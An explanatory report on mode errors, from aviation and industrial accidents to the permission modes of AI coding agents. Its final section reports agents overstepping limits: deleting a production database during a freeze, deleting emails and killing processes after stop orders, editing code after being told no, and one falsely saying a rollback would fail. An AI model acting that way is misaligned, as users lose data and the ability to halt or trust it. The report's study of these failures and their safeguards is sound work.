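No published safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines with actively controlled stability, as ISO noted in the proposal for a new standard. That project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and a planned second part will cover applications.

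The project was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025). A year later, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft, which committee members comment on before a wider vote. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025. Publication before mid-2028 therefore looks unlikely, and Digit 5 should reach customers first.

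In August 2026, China's industry ministry also proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On December 2, it announced a consultation on plans for several mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so binding requirements are not imminent.

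### Keeping the safety functions apart from the AI

Companies that build AI-driven robots have largely kept the old principle of separating the part that stops the machine from the part that decides what it does. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a robot computer with a safety processor that has its own power supply, clock and connections and is physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. In NVIDIA's reference design for monitoring a worksite with cameras, a finite state machine on the safety processor controls when a robot slows or stops. Agility is building the computer into Digit's system for detecting people. It has also added an independent safety layer from FORT Robotics, including a hand-held control that lets a supervisor stop a robot (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

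Separate hardware protects the stopping logic from a crash or a bad decision in the AI, but not from bad information. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a forklift that loads trailers keeps stopping because its sensors mistake the trailer walls for obstacles. When the cameras show the forklift inside the trailer and nobody in the loading area, the state machine switches off the forklift's onboard safety system so that the forklift can work faster, and switches the system back on when a worker appears. The state machine relies on an AI vision model to locate people. A second monitor restores the onboard protections if a camera is blocked or the lights go out, but if the model overlooks a worker in good light, the state machine may leave the protections off.

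## Why do trained people lose track of the mode a machine is in?

An armed mode is safe only if the people around the machine know when it is on. Pilots, naval crews and reactor operators have years of training and displays that show the state of their equipment, yet investigators have repeatedly found that they were mistaken about that state. Around 1980, researchers began to study why this happens, mostly among people using word processors, and about a decade later they turned to aircraft cockpits.

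### The right action in the wrong situation

The psychologist Donald Norman treated mode errors as one kind of slip, an action the person did not intend. His paper *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, including pilot errors and 200 slips he had collected himself. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and then does what would have been right if the judgement had been correct. For example, one man picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it.

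The term comes from text editors that had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In Bravo, an editor developed at Xerox, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole document and left no way to undo the damage. E selected everything, D deleted it, I started an insertion, and T became the only letter in the document.

Norman's theory may also explain why training doesn't prevent such slips. A skilled person only has to start a familiar action deliberately, and its steps then follow largely automatically. Norman gives the example of someone who sets out for the fish shop, follows the usual route without thinking, and arrives home without fish. Practice makes people faster partly because they stop attending to each step, including checking the mode.

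People catch a slip by noticing a difference between what they intended and what happened. If the two modes look alike until the damage is done, they can't catch the slip in time. *Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents in complex systems, therefore treats mode errors as failures of the person and the machine together. Its chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that these errors require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

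### Machines that change mode by themselves

The early text editors changed mode only when the user did something. Aircraft automation also changes mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range. A pilot who has touched nothing can therefore be wrong about the mode, and may fail to step in as a result.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, argued that the older idea of mode error was too narrow for such machines. They used "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Their best-known paper on this, *How in the world did we ever get into that mode* (1995), grew out of studies for NASA. They describe those studies in detail in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993).

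A user can also change the mode as a side effect of doing something else. In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in a mode called Open Descent, in which the engines go to idle and altitude limits entered earlier no longer apply. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot entered it by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, probably without realising that this would change the mode. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact. An AI agent's harness would create a similar risk if approving a plan also armed the agent.

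### What the pilot studies found

The studies involved pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route automatically. In the first, Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown this type of aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if an aircraft is climbing at a set rate and its speed strays too far, the system switches to another mode, and the rate of climb can change dramatically.

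For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft in 15 simulator sessions. They soon mastered the basics, but in the later sessions they had much the same difficulties as the experienced pilots in the survey.

The third study put 20 pilots through a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. Fourteen had flown automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks.

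In one task, 20 pilots described how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard practice and didn't know what it prevented. The pilots only described the procedure, so the result measures what they knew rather than what they would have done on a runway.

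The experimenters also switched off the simulated signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. An agent interface that shows a banner when the agent is disarmed, and nothing when it is armed, would similarly rely on people noticing that the banner is gone.

Some pilots made the opposite mistake and thought a mode was on when it wasn't. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it.

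Only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, which would overstate the problem. But the experiment suggests that surveys can also understate it, because pilots are often unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One participant commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes, and the situations that would reveal a misunderstanding are rare.

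### Air Inter 148: one display for two quantities

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The captain had briefed a 3.3-degree descent. A single knob and display window on the autopilot panel served two modes, one for the angle of descent and one for its speed. The window would have shown "-3.3" in angle mode, while "-33" in speed mode meant 3,300 feet per minute, according to *Airbus A320-111* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

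The approach required a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. It hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 people died.

The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992* (1993) did not establish with certainty why the descent rate was so high. Its chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* calls it "quite probable" that the crew either had the wrong mode or set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the panel malfunctioned. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

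The display did show the active mode next to the number. The certification rules required an indication of the mode, and the position of the selector button didn't count as one. Neither pilot noticed the problem in time, although the aircraft's attitude and increasing speed also showed the steep descent. The Commission of Investigation attributed this partly to a sudden burst of work while both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and partly to poor communication between them. The aircraft also had no system to warn them that they were getting too close to the ground.

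Airbus later changed the display to show "-3300" in the speed mode, so the difference appears in the number a pilot is already looking at when setting the descent.

### USS *John S. McCain*: not knowing who is in control

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait. A sailor transferring control of the engines' thrust from one bridge station to another unintentionally transferred the steering too. The helmsman found he could no longer steer and believed the steering had failed. Steering was available throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a press release from the US accident investigator, the NTSB.

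The ship turned left with its two propeller shafts running at different speeds. Three minutes later, a sailor at the steering station in the stern took control without knowing that the station was set to 33 degrees left rudder. According to the US Naval Safety Command, this swung the rudder hard left, and control changed hands several more times. The ship turned into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

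Before the US Navy destroyer John S McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC, its steering system was in a backup manual mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. The bridge also had an emergency button that would have restored control, and investigators found that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, according to PassageMaker. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to inadequate training and procedures. Several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

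The single-point-of-control rule for industrial robots would not have been enough here, because the crew also needed to know which station was active.

### The Hawaii missile alert: mistaking a drill for an attack

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill by playing a recording over the telephone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing only that sentence. At 8:07 a.m., he sent a live missile warning to phones and broadcasters across the state. Wiley (2018) gives this timeline in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, written for the Federal Communications Commission.

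The officer had refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not yet rule out that the officer had meant to send a test and picked the wrong menu item. The final report, quoted in the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, accepts that he believed the threat was real. If so, he understood the software's mode correctly, and his mistake was about the threat. This fits Norman's definition of a mode error as a misjudged situation, but a clearer label on the live menu item would not have helped.

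The officer had to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he did so because he believed the attack was real. Tests and real alerts used the same confirmation question, screen and log-in. Wiley notes that other agencies commonly put live alerts behind a separate log-in or in a separate program. Those measures protect against choosing the wrong item by accident, but a sincere mistake has to be caught by someone else. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that sign-off by a second officer would have prevented the alert, because nobody else there thought the attack was real. Hawaii has since required two people to validate every alert and test.

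The agency cancelled the alert after five minutes, but this only stopped further transmission. A correction took 38 minutes, partly because nobody had prepared a procedure for a false alarm.

### Therac-25: removing the hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine with two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current hit a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. If the strong beam was on without the target in its path, the patient received a massive overdose.

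Earlier models had independent hardware that prevented this combination. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left most of it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed at least three patients.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She made the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software failed to apply it to the beam. The screen showed the corrected entry and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. After a fraction of a second, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. Operators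 saw minor malfunctions often, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

The Therac-25 operator had made a mode error and corrected it, and the display showed the correction. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks shut the machine down before it could harm anyone. The manufacturer eventually added hardware interlocks to the Therac-25.

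### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the system cut the power that held the valve open. The operators concluded that the valve was closed, but the light only indicated that the system had commanded it to close.

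Cooling water escaped through the open relief valve for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve. The high temperature in the relief valve's outlet pipe was a sign that the valve was open, but the operators discounted it because the valve had been leaking before the accident. Meanwhile, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because a misleading gauge reading suggested that there was too much water in the system. About half the reactor core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, also criticised the operators' training and the industry's failure to pass on warnings from a similar incident at another plant.

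An agent's status display can mislead people in the same way. Suppose an employee clicks "disarm" and the screen changes to "disarmed", but the request to revoke the agent's database credential fails. The screen shows what the employee requested, but the agent can still delete records. A display based on what the database currently accepts from the agent would avoid this.

### The case for abolishing modes

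Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought software should have as few modes as possible. In the 1970s, he watched people with no experience of computers try to use text editors and saw that modes kept causing them to make mistakes.

Gypsy, the word processor he built with Timothy Mott, removed modes by changing the order of operations. To move a paragraph in an older editor, the user typically gave the "move" command first, and the editor then treated whatever came next as part of the move. In Gypsy, the user selected the text, cut it and later pasted it somewhere else. Each command took effect immediately, and typing always inserted text, even between the cut and the paste.

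Another way to remove modes is to give each function its own control. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes people who threw away their universal remote after repeatedly turning off the television by mistake, and went back to one remote per device. The equivalent for AI would be two agents, one that can only read and one that can delete.

Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that indicators can't reliably prevent mode errors because people attend to their work rather than to the indicators. He defined an interface as modal if the same gesture can have different results depending on a state that the user isn't attending to. A typist who leaves Caps Lock on, for example, usually notices the capital letters before the keyboard light. Air Inter 148 supports Raskin's argument, since the label was there but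 both pilots were busy with something else.

### The case for visible modes

Tesler's solution suits text editors because their users rarely need the same keystroke to have two meanings. But some modes exist so that the same action can have a different effect. A drill is only useful if staff can practise the real procedure without sending a real alert, and a disarmed agent is only useful if a request to delete records produces a proposal instead of a deletion. If such an agent were split in two, users would still have to know which one they were talking to.

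Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) turned his work on slips into advice for designers. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, mode errors call for better feedback, and a system should show its state clearly and, ideally, unambiguously. Norman later applied the same argument to aircraft and factories in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), where he blames poor feedback for many of the difficulties that people attribute to automation itself.

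Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes first, though they acknowledge that customers' differing demands push designers to add modes and complexity. The 737-300 had at least five methods of changing altitude. For the modes that remain, they suggest signals that people can hear or feel, because a pilot's eyes are often busy, and displays that show what the automation has recently done and is about to do.

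Signals don't stop someone from entering a dangerous mode by accident. One remedy is a forcing function, which blocks further action until the user corrects a problem. Sarter and Woods warn that this works only if the system can detect which action is wrong. Otherwise, it has to prompt users about almost every action and interrupts them at bad moments. They also consider requiring every member of a team to agree to each input, but doubt that this would save any work. These objections are weaker for a system with one dangerous mode that people seldom need, since it only has to prompt them about the switch into that mode. Hawaii's two-person rule is practical because real missile alerts are extremely rare.

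### Quasimodes

Raskin's compromise was the quasimode, which lasts only while the user keeps doing something physical, such as holding down a key. Shift is a quasimode that produces capital letters, as the Caps Lock mode does, but the user can feel that they are holding Shift, and they don't have to remember to turn it off because letting go ends the effect.

Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested this idea in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992). Participants edited text and switched modes with either a keyboard or a foot pedal. Holding down the pedal reduced mode errors more than changing the colour of the screen did. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed reduced errors more than one that stayed down by itself, which suggests that the continued effort helped people keep track of the mode.

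The enabling device on a robot's teach pendant is also a quasimode, because the robot stops when the technician lets go. On the *John S. McCain*, by contrast, steering control stayed at the station that had last received it.

Having a person hold down a button to keep the agent armed would suit an agent that needs two minutes to delete a reviewed list of records, but not one that pays invoices overnight. A person who has to hold a button for hours will probably find a way to wedge it down. A time limit can end the armed mode in such cases, but until it expires the agent stays armed even if the person has stopped paying attention. Holding a button also doesn't stop the agent from working on the wrong database.

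## What permission modes do current AI agents offer?

Current AI agents have permission modes that range from asking the user before nearly every action to asking before almost none. The most detailed descriptions of these modes cover coding agents, come from the companies that make them, and go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's instructions for leaving plan mode in Claude Code changed between September and late November 2026.

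### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In a terminal, users switch between most of them by pressing Shift+Tab.

| Mode | What runs without asking | How a user enters it | Status bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | Shift+Tab, a startup option or a settings file | ⏸ manual mode on |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Shift+Tab from manual | ⏵⏵ accept edits on |
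| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the reviewer model allows | Shift+Tab from accept edits, or typing /plan before a request | ⏸ plan mode on |
| Auto | Almost everything that the reviewer model doesn't block | Usual starting mode; also Shift+Tab or an option in some approval prompts | ⏵⏵ auto mode on |
| Don't ask | What manual mode runs unasked, plus pre-approved actions; Claude Code refuses the rest | A startup option or a settings file | ⏵⏵ don't ask on |
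| Bypass | Almost everything | Shift+Tab, but only if the user enabled bypass when starting the session | ⏵⏵ bypass permissions on |

Some of the mode names are misleading. In accept-edits mode, the agent can also move and delete files without asking, so a user who expects to accept only edits may lose files that have no backup.

The modes also don't form a scale from strict to loose. "Don't ask" refuses anything that wasn't approved in advance, although its name sounds like "bypass". Switching from auto to manual can loosen the controls. Users can write rules that pre-approve commands, and some rules are broad enough to cover any Python program, which could do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the commands go to the reviewer model, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to manual to be careful may therefore let Python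 programs run without a prompt or review. About 43% of active terminal users had such broad rules in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Codex's three settings

Besides its sandbox and approval policy, OpenAI's Codex has a setting for who reviews approval requests:

| Setting | What it determines | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | What the agent's commands can reach | *read-only*; *workspace-write*, which allows edits in the project folder; *danger-full-access*, which removes the limits |
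| Approval policy | When the agent has to ask | *untrusted*, before any command not on a trusted list; *on-request*, when it needs to go beyond the sandbox; *never* |
| Reviewer | Who answers | *user*, or *auto_review*, a reviewer model |

How dangerous the agent is depends on both its approval policy and its sandbox. With the policy set to *never*, an agent in a read-only sandbox can only read files, while one with full access can delete them all without asking. OpenAI calls the second combination "full access."

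Most people choose from a menu that bundles the settings. As of September, OpenAI's menu had three choices. "Ask for approval" combines *workspace-write*, *on-request* and a human reviewer. "Approve for me" keeps the same sandbox but sends requests to the reviewer model. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the prompts. "Approve for me" is the newest. Until April 2026, users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

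OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the middle choice as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer model only sees requests to go beyond the sandbox, so anything the sandbox allows runs without review. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer then checks again. Faramesh similarly re-evaluates an action after a person has approved it.

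According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex initially recommends *workspace-write* for folders under version control and *read-only* for other folders. This is a sensible way to account for reversibility, because version control keeps earlier copies of files, though only of files that someone has committed.

Codex comes closest to a disarmed mode when the read-only sandbox is combined with the approval policy *never*. But the sandbox only confines commands on the user's computer, and a connected app, such as an email service, acts on its own servers. Codex always requires approval for app tools whose descriptions mark them as destructive, so this protection depends on the app's developer labelling them correctly.

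"Auto" means different things in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model decides whether to allow an action. Codex's "Auto" preset combines *workspace-write* with *on-request*, and a person answers the approval prompts unless the user has chosen otherwise.

### Browsers, connected apps and databases

A coding agent's sandbox can distinguish reading a file from changing it. This is harder in a browser, where opening a product page and ordering the product can each take one click. Either the user or the reviewer model must approve each new website before Codex's browser tool visits it. When Codex operates other programs on the computer, requests to use a new program go to the user. Approval by website controls only where the agent goes, so letting it compare prices in a shop also lets it onto the site where orders are placed.

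According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, two accounts connected to the same app can have different permissions. A user who approves every email ChatGPT sends from a work address therefore can't assume that it will also ask before sending one from a private address.

CoCo, an agent from the database company Snowflake, can change both code and company data. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes three modes. Default Approvals prompts the user about new or risky actions, Auto adds a reviewer model, and Bypass Approvals removes nearly all prompts. Even then, CoCo asks before running code inside a web page or reading the clipboard, which may contain a password.

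CoCo's approvals for database commands are unusually specific. Each approval covers only the exact command shown, so CoCo asks again if the target changes. The retailer's employee in the earlier example would get a second prompt if the agent tried to delete records from a different table. CoCo may also ask again about a stored procedure, a program saved in the database, even after the user has chosen "always allow", because it can't always determine what the procedure does.

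### Who can change the mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, having found in tests that the reviewer model caught more dangerous commands than people did. By late November, according to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with the configuration for US health data. Sessions in those organisations start in manual mode, as do automated runs without a person present.

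Users who had already chosen a default mode kept it. The others saw a notice once, at the top of their first session in auto mode. Anyone who missed it might not have known that Claude Code would now run commands without a permission prompt.

Manual mode used to be the default, and its value in settings files is still `default`, although most sessions now start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. An administrator who reads `"defaultMode": "default"` could easily think it selects auto mode.

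A project's settings can't put a terminal session into auto or bypass mode, so downloading a project with unsafe settings doesn't directly arm the agent. However, if the project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the user's personal default, and applies the built-in default instead. The built-in default is now usually auto, so a user who had chosen manual could still end up in auto mode. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on this point, since according to its troubleshooting advice, such sessions start in manual mode.

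During a session, pressing Shift+Tab switches from manual to accept edits and then to plan. If bypass and auto are both available, they come next, in that order. Getting from manual to auto takes four presses, and the third selects bypass. A user who stops one press early leaves the agent with almost no checks. If the agent is already working, it could also run a command in bypass mode before the user reaches auto. A separate command for entering bypass mode would avoid both problems.

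Claude Code's interface is modal in Raskin's sense. When the agent has finished a plan and is asking for approval, pressing Shift+Tab instead approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. To leave plan mode without approving, the user has to press Escape first. In September, Anthropic's instructions for leaving were to press Shift+Tab again, so a user who learned the shortcut then could now approve a plan while trying to abandon it.

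Approving a plan also changes the mode, as selecting a lower altitude did for the pilot at Bangalore. The user can approve the plan and review each edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode. If the session started with bypass enabled, the second option instead switches to bypass for the rest of the session, and its label includes "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals. Some prompts for a single shell command also let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode in one step, so the user makes a decision about many later commands while looking at only one.

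Claude Code also pauses auto mode automatically and goes back to asking the user for permission if the reviewer model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Codex instead ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

How long a chosen mode lasts depends on the product and sometimes on the interface. As of September, choosing bypass in Claude Code's extension for VS Code, a code editor, affected only that conversation. The desktop app remembered the chosen mode for each folder, except plan mode. In CoCo, changing the mode in one chat changes it in every chat and project on the same computer, so a developer who chooses bypass for a routine job in a test project also removes the prompts from a chat working on production data. Snowflake advises switching back as soon as the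 job is done, but the developer has to remember to do it.

Both products limit the agent's ability to change its own mode. According to Anthropic, asking Claude in the chat to switch modes has no effect. Codex keeps a project's Codex settings folder read-only while the agent works in the default sandbox, so the agent can't widen its permissions by editing those settings. Claude Code also gives its own settings files special protection, but not in bypass mode.

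Codex is better than Claude Code at separating the availability of a dangerous mode from its use. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable full access in the settings before it appears in the menu. Enabling it doesn't select the mode or affect existing chats. The draft robot standard similarly separates selecting a mode from activating it. In a Claude Code terminal session, making bypass mode available stops the enforcement of plan mode's restrictions, even if the user doesn't select bypass.

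### What enforces the mode

Claude Code seems to have done little to enforce its plan mode in December 2025. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, had expected the mode to make the agent's tools read-only. He found that it mainly added instructions to the context window not to edit anything except the plan, with reminders at intervals. The model still had its file-editing tools and used them to write the plan. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. The model could also enter plan mode by itself through a tool call.

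By late November 2026, Claude Code had begun enforcing plan mode in most sessions. It blocks edits to the user's files until the user approves the plan. Shell commands can change files too, so the reviewer model checks them if auto mode is available. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside a list of read-only ones. With the reviewer model, the agent isn't fully disarmed, because the model could wrongly allow a command that changes something.

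Interactive terminal sessions in which bypass is available are the exception. They still work much as Ronacher described, even if the user never switches to bypass. This includes sessions started with an option that adds bypass to the Shift+Tab cycle without activating it.

Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, although the share may have fallen since auto became the default. Users in those sessions may switch to plan mode because they are about to discuss a risky change. Anthropic has narrowed the problem. In its September documentation, the same exception applied to every kind of session, but in the November version the blocks remain in VS Code's chat panel and in automated runs.

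A few protections apply in all of Claude Code's modes. Users can write "ask" rules that force a prompt and "deny" rules that block matching actions even in bypass mode, though an installed add-on can override some deny rules. Claude Code also has a safeguard against deleting critical folders, such as the user's home folder or the agent's working folder. In auto and bypass modes, if nobody answers the terminal prompt for such a deletion within two minutes, Claude Code refuses it.

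The safeguard for critical folders covers only two deletion commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, and can miss some forms of those. Other commands can delete the same folders. Recent versions also let users turn off the prompt in bypass mode with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment whose contents the user doesn't need to keep.

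The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, but a user can still be wrong about which limits are in force. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, which was in beta in July. A profile can, for example, let the agent edit a project but not read the files that contain its passwords. Codex ignores the profile if any loaded settings file contains an older sandbox setting, unless an administrator has required profiles. The developer who wrote the profile may then believe the passwords are off limits when the agent can read them.

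Software errors can have the same effect. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's release notes, lists an 18 November fix for a bug that could remove existing sandbox restrictions when a user changed permissions. The fix also covered child threads, which are conversations that branch off from another conversation.

### Who can see the mode

Claude Code's status bar names the current mode, but its symbols are less helpful. It shows a pause sign in manual and plan modes and a double arrow in the other four. "Don't ask" mode, which blocks everything outside its limits, therefore has the same symbol as bypass mode, which allows almost everything. The pause sign also appears in a plan mode that doesn't block edits. CoCo's icons reflect the risk better, with a shield for default approvals, a shield with a check mark for auto, and a warning sign for bypass.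 Codex can show the permissions and the approval mode in its terminal's status line.

These displays are less reliable away from the computer where the agent is running. Anthropic lets users follow a local Claude Code session from a phone or a web page, where a menu shows the session's mode. As of September, that menu never showed when a session was in bypass mode. If a colleague at the computer switched from manual to bypass, an engineer watching on her phone would still see "Manual". She would also stop receiving most approval prompts, but could easily assume the agent had nothing risky to do.

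## How have AI agents acted when their users thought they could not?

Since July 2025, users have reported that several AI agents deleted data or changed files when the users thought the agents could only read, propose changes or work on a test copy. In some cases, the user had only told the agent not to act, or the product had a restricted mode that failed to stop the agent or changed without the user changing it. In others, the agent had more authority than anyone intended, acted on the wrong target, or ran without approval prompts because the user had turned them off. Most of the reports concern coding agents, and nearly all the damage was to data, although OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation.

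These cases come from people who chose to post about them, so they show how such failures happen but not how often. Much of the detail comes from explanations the agents wrote afterwards. These are weak evidence, because a model asked why it did something composes a plausible answer from the text in its context window. Logs, and admissions by the companies involved, are stronger evidence.

### The restriction was only an instruction

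In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. He believed a "code and action freeze" was in force and the agent would leave the live system alone. According to Fortune, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. He also announced that Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only. This suggests that no such mode had existed to enforce Lemkin's freeze, which was probably just a written instruction to the model.

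Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. He later said that he should have challenged this. The often-repeated claim that the agent "panicked" also comes from the agent's own replies, so it deserves the same doubt.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the conversation.

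The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, and it kept issuing commands. One command included a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She didn't say how many emails were affected, and she may have been able to recover some from the trash.

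Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which dropped her instruction. The screenshot can't confirm this, but it fits how compaction works. It would also explain why the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, where the session never grew long enough to need summarising. Testing an instruction in a short session therefore shows little about whether it will be kept in a long one.

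Compaction can't explain why the agent also ignored messages that had just arrived. They may have been waiting in a queue until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have read them and carried on. Either way, Yue could control the agent remotely only through the chat. Her messages could take effect only through the agent she was trying to stop, whereas a robot's emergency stop works whatever the welding program is doing.

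Answering "no" to an agent's question can fail for a similar reason. In *Shall i implement it?*, bretonium (2026) posted a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether to implement a change, was told no and made the change anyway. The answer apparently went back to the model as more text to interpret, and no software blocked the next edit, even though the question looked like an approval prompt.

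### Cursor's plan mode did not hold

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its plan mode is supposed to let the agent study a project and write a plan without changing anything. Users have reported since December 2025 that the agent sometimes makes changes anyway.

The most dramatic report, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, is also the hardest to interpret. According to the report, on 8 December 2025 a user had an agent working on two remote machines that ran automated tests. The agent took some log folders for stale copies and deleted them with `rm -rf`, which removes folders without asking. About 70 files disappeared from each machine. The agent then tried to repair the damage and made it worse. When the user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", it acknowledged the instruction and then killed running processes.

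The losses were modest. On one machine, the version-control system Git restored every file. On the other, the files were still missing when the user posted, and a test run that the agent had interrupted may have lost its results.

The agent wrote that incident report at the user's request. The user claims that "most" of the damage happened in plan mode. In the report's passage on plan mode, the agent mentions killing and starting processes but not the deletion, so the `rm -rf` may have come earlier, while the agent was allowed to act.

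A Cursor employee called this "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" and asked for the request IDs, a screenshot, and confirmation that the plan mode indicator had been on. The thread closed without an answer. The reply is evidence that Cursor took the complaint seriously, but not that it had verified what happened.

Later threads provide better evidence. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a user of a February 2026 version of Cursor asked the agent to change a plan, and it changed the code instead. This user supplied the request identifiers. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue, that the agent sometimes ignored the limits of planning mode, and that they had seen similar reports across different models and setups.

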